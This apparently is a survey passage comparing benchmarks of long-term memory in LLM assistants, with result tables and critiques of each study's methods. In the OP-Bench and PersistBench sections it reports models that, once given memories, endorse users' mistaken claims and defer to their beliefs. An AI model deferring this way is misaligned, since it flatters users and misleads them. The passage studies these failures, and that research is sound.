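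LoCoMo, LongMemEval and most of their successors consist largely of dialogue written by language models. *REALTALK*, the source of the multi-hop result on event summaries, uses conversations between people instead. Lee and colleagues recruited ten native English speakers from the United States, aged 18 to 25, and had each message two partners over about three weeks. The ten resulting conversations average 894 turns and 17,100 tokens, compared with 588 turns and 13,400 tokens in LoCoMo. A separate group of annotators then wrote 728 questions.

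The real conversations differ from LoCoMo's generated ones mainly in tone. Real pairs became closer gradually and expressed a wide range of emotions, while the generated speakers were intimate from the start, mostly positive, and excessively sympathetic. Real people also changed their style from one partner to another, which the generated speakers hardly did.

Model-generated wording may make retrieval look better than it is. A model asked to work a fact into a chat tends to state it in a full sentence, using the same nouns as the later question. A person who has already discussed a job interview may write only "it went ok i think", and a search for "interview" would miss that message. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem in LongMemEval by having simulated users reveal facts indirectly, but a model still wrote the sentences. The size of the effect is unknown, because measuring it would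 require the same facts and questions in both generated and human wording.

*REALTALK* isn't entirely natural either. Participants had to send at least 50 messages a day and were encouraged to mention times and places, such as "last friday". The researchers also chose the pairs and asked them to chat as friends would, so the conversations aren't evidence of how people talk to an assistant. *MemUse* provides that evidence because its users wrote to an assistant for four months, but they also had a monthly word quota.

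### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

An assistant may need memory to complete a task, where recalling the past accurately is only one step. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks, each a chain of linked subtasks in separate sessions. In a shopping task, for example, an agent buys a television in one session and must remember its size to choose a stand in another. The other tasks involve planning a group trip as more travellers join, searching the web with a condition added at each step, and writing proofs in mathematics and physics that build on earlier results.

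All runs below used GPT-5-mini, which the results table labels GPT-5.1-mini. Shopping scores are the share of subtasks completed, travel scores are the share of constraints met, and the other scores are the share of tasks whose final subtask was correct.

| Memory | Shopping (%) | Travel (%) | Web search (%) | Mathematics (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 58 | 52 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
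| Raw retrieval, BM25 | 56 | 45 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Raw retrieval, text-embedding-3-small | 55 | 50 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| Mem0 | 45 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Average of five explicit-memory systems | 41 | 24 | 15 | 16 | 33 |

Explicit memory clearly helped only in web search, where a task produces about 122,000 tokens and full context nearly always failed. Even there, plain keyword search did better than Mem0. In shopping and travel, a summary that drops a measurement or a time slot can ruin every later step, and the systems that rewrote the history scored on average 17 and 28 points below full context. *MemoryArena* also reports consistent gains from external memory in formal reasoning, but its scores don't support this for the explicit-memory systems. Retrieval with text-embedding-3-small gained four points in mathematics, but on only 40 tasks.

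Parts of the benchmark are too hard to separate systems. Almost no run completed a whole shopping or travel task. When *Harness the Memory* reran the travel tasks with a smaller agent, Qwen3-8B, every type of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on the lenient measure. The main comparison also has no run without memory, so it can't show how well an agent does when it treats each session as new.

### Conversations that react to the assistant

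LoCoMo and LongMemEval give every system the same conversation history, whereas a real assistant's questions and replies affect what the user says next. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) lets the history vary with the assistant's replies. GPT-4.1 plays one of 20 users, each with a planned series of changes in circumstances. The simulated user opens each session with a fixed message that reveals part of their situation, then responds freely to the assistant. After each stage, the assistant answers multiple-choice questions about which advice now suits the user.

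The test has a floor and a ceiling built in. The team measures how well the assistant would do by guessing, and how well it does when given the user's true circumstances, and computes

Memory score = (accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (accuracy with true circumstances − guessing accuracy)

A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is as good as perfect memory. The team ran each system in live conversation and again on conversations GPT-4.1 had already held. The results here use GPT-4.1-mini as the assistant.

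| Memory | Live conversation | Reused conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, default settings | 0.291 | 0.253 |
| Extracted facts, 10 retrieved instead of 30 | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Raw-history retrieval | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| Full context | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Notes kept in the prompt | 0.172 | 0.199 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reused conversations can mislead developers, since the best settings in live conversation ranked fourth of ten on the reused data. Extracted facts ranked first and retrieval second in both cases, but the default extraction system's lead over retrieval fell from 0.064 in live conversation to 0.012 on the reused data. If that pattern holds elsewhere, benchmarks with fixed histories understate what explicit memory adds. The evidence for it is thin, because the study used 20 simulated users and its retrieval baseline had no reranker. Every system also missed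 at least 70% of the possible benefit of memory.

### Remembering how to work with someone

Some useful memories are about the working relationship between user and assistant. For example, if a user asks for complaint letters without apologies, a good assistant would leave apologies out in later sessions without being asked again. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests for such memories, along with ordinary facts about the user, in 61,210 questions on generated conversations.

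Tao and colleagues tested 20 models, 16 open-weight and four proprietary, that each built their own memory and answered from it. The open-weight models averaged 47.7% and the proprietary ones 57.4%. When given the correct memories instead, they averaged 90.6% and 91.2%, respectively. The models had recorded only 15% to 18% of the entries that annotators marked as worth keeping, and most of their deletions were wrong.

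Tao's team also compared two ways of building the working-relationship memories. Recording what the user said as well as what the assistant said improved answers for 17 of the 20 models, by an average of 3.2 points for the open-weight models and 3.7 for the proprietary ones. The paper lists a no-memory baseline but gives no scores for it, so some of these answers may be ones any sensible assistant would give without memory. The benchmark tests whether a model can state how it should behave, so a model that passes might still apologise in the letter.

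*Beyond Recall* tests a related skill, predicting how a person would react to a new situation. Its author split 14 historical autobiographies in half, built a 7,000-token description of each writer's habits of thought from the first half, and asked models to predict reactions found in the second. The description helped most with writers the model knew little about and on questions that needed interpretation, but it sometimes made answers to plain recall questions worse. The author also developed the method being tested, so the size of the benefit may be overstated.

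### When memory makes answers worse

A stored fact can also spoil a reply that didn't need it. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 prompts based on LoCoMo's speakers to measure this effect against a no-memory baseline. Some prompts have nothing to do with the user's history, some invite the model to endorse a mistaken claim, and others check whether it keeps giving the same personalised reply. These scores are for GPT-4o-mini, and higher is better.

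| Method | Unrelated prompts | Mistaken claims | All prompts | LoCoMo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | Not given |
| Raw-history retrieval | 77.6 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

The first column overstates the harm a little, because a model without memory has no personal facts to misuse and scores nearly 100 automatically. The second is more worrying, because the same model resisted mistaken claims about half as well once it had any kind of memory. MemOS and MemU did better than retrieval on LoCoMo but worse on unrelated prompts, so a developer who tuned only for recall would have chosen the more intrusive systems. Mem0's 6.1% on LoCoMo is about a tenth of what other teams measured, so something probably went wrong in that run, and Mem0's other scores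 are doubtful too. *OP-Bench* found that the memory systems returned entries even when a prompt had nothing to do with them, so the model had to ignore them itself.

Stronger models have the same problem. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with an average of ten memories in their prompts. For the median model, memories leaked into unrelated topics in 53% of cases and led to deference to the user's beliefs in about 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4% and 59%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the team searched for prompts that provoked failures and counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. The controls still suggest that memory was the cause. Giving a model another user's memories cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing memories made it much less deferential.

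Filtering the memories reduces leakage but causes more failures on questions that need a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to zero and deference from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, those failures rose only from 19% to 27%, but leakage fell only to 31% and deference hardly changed.
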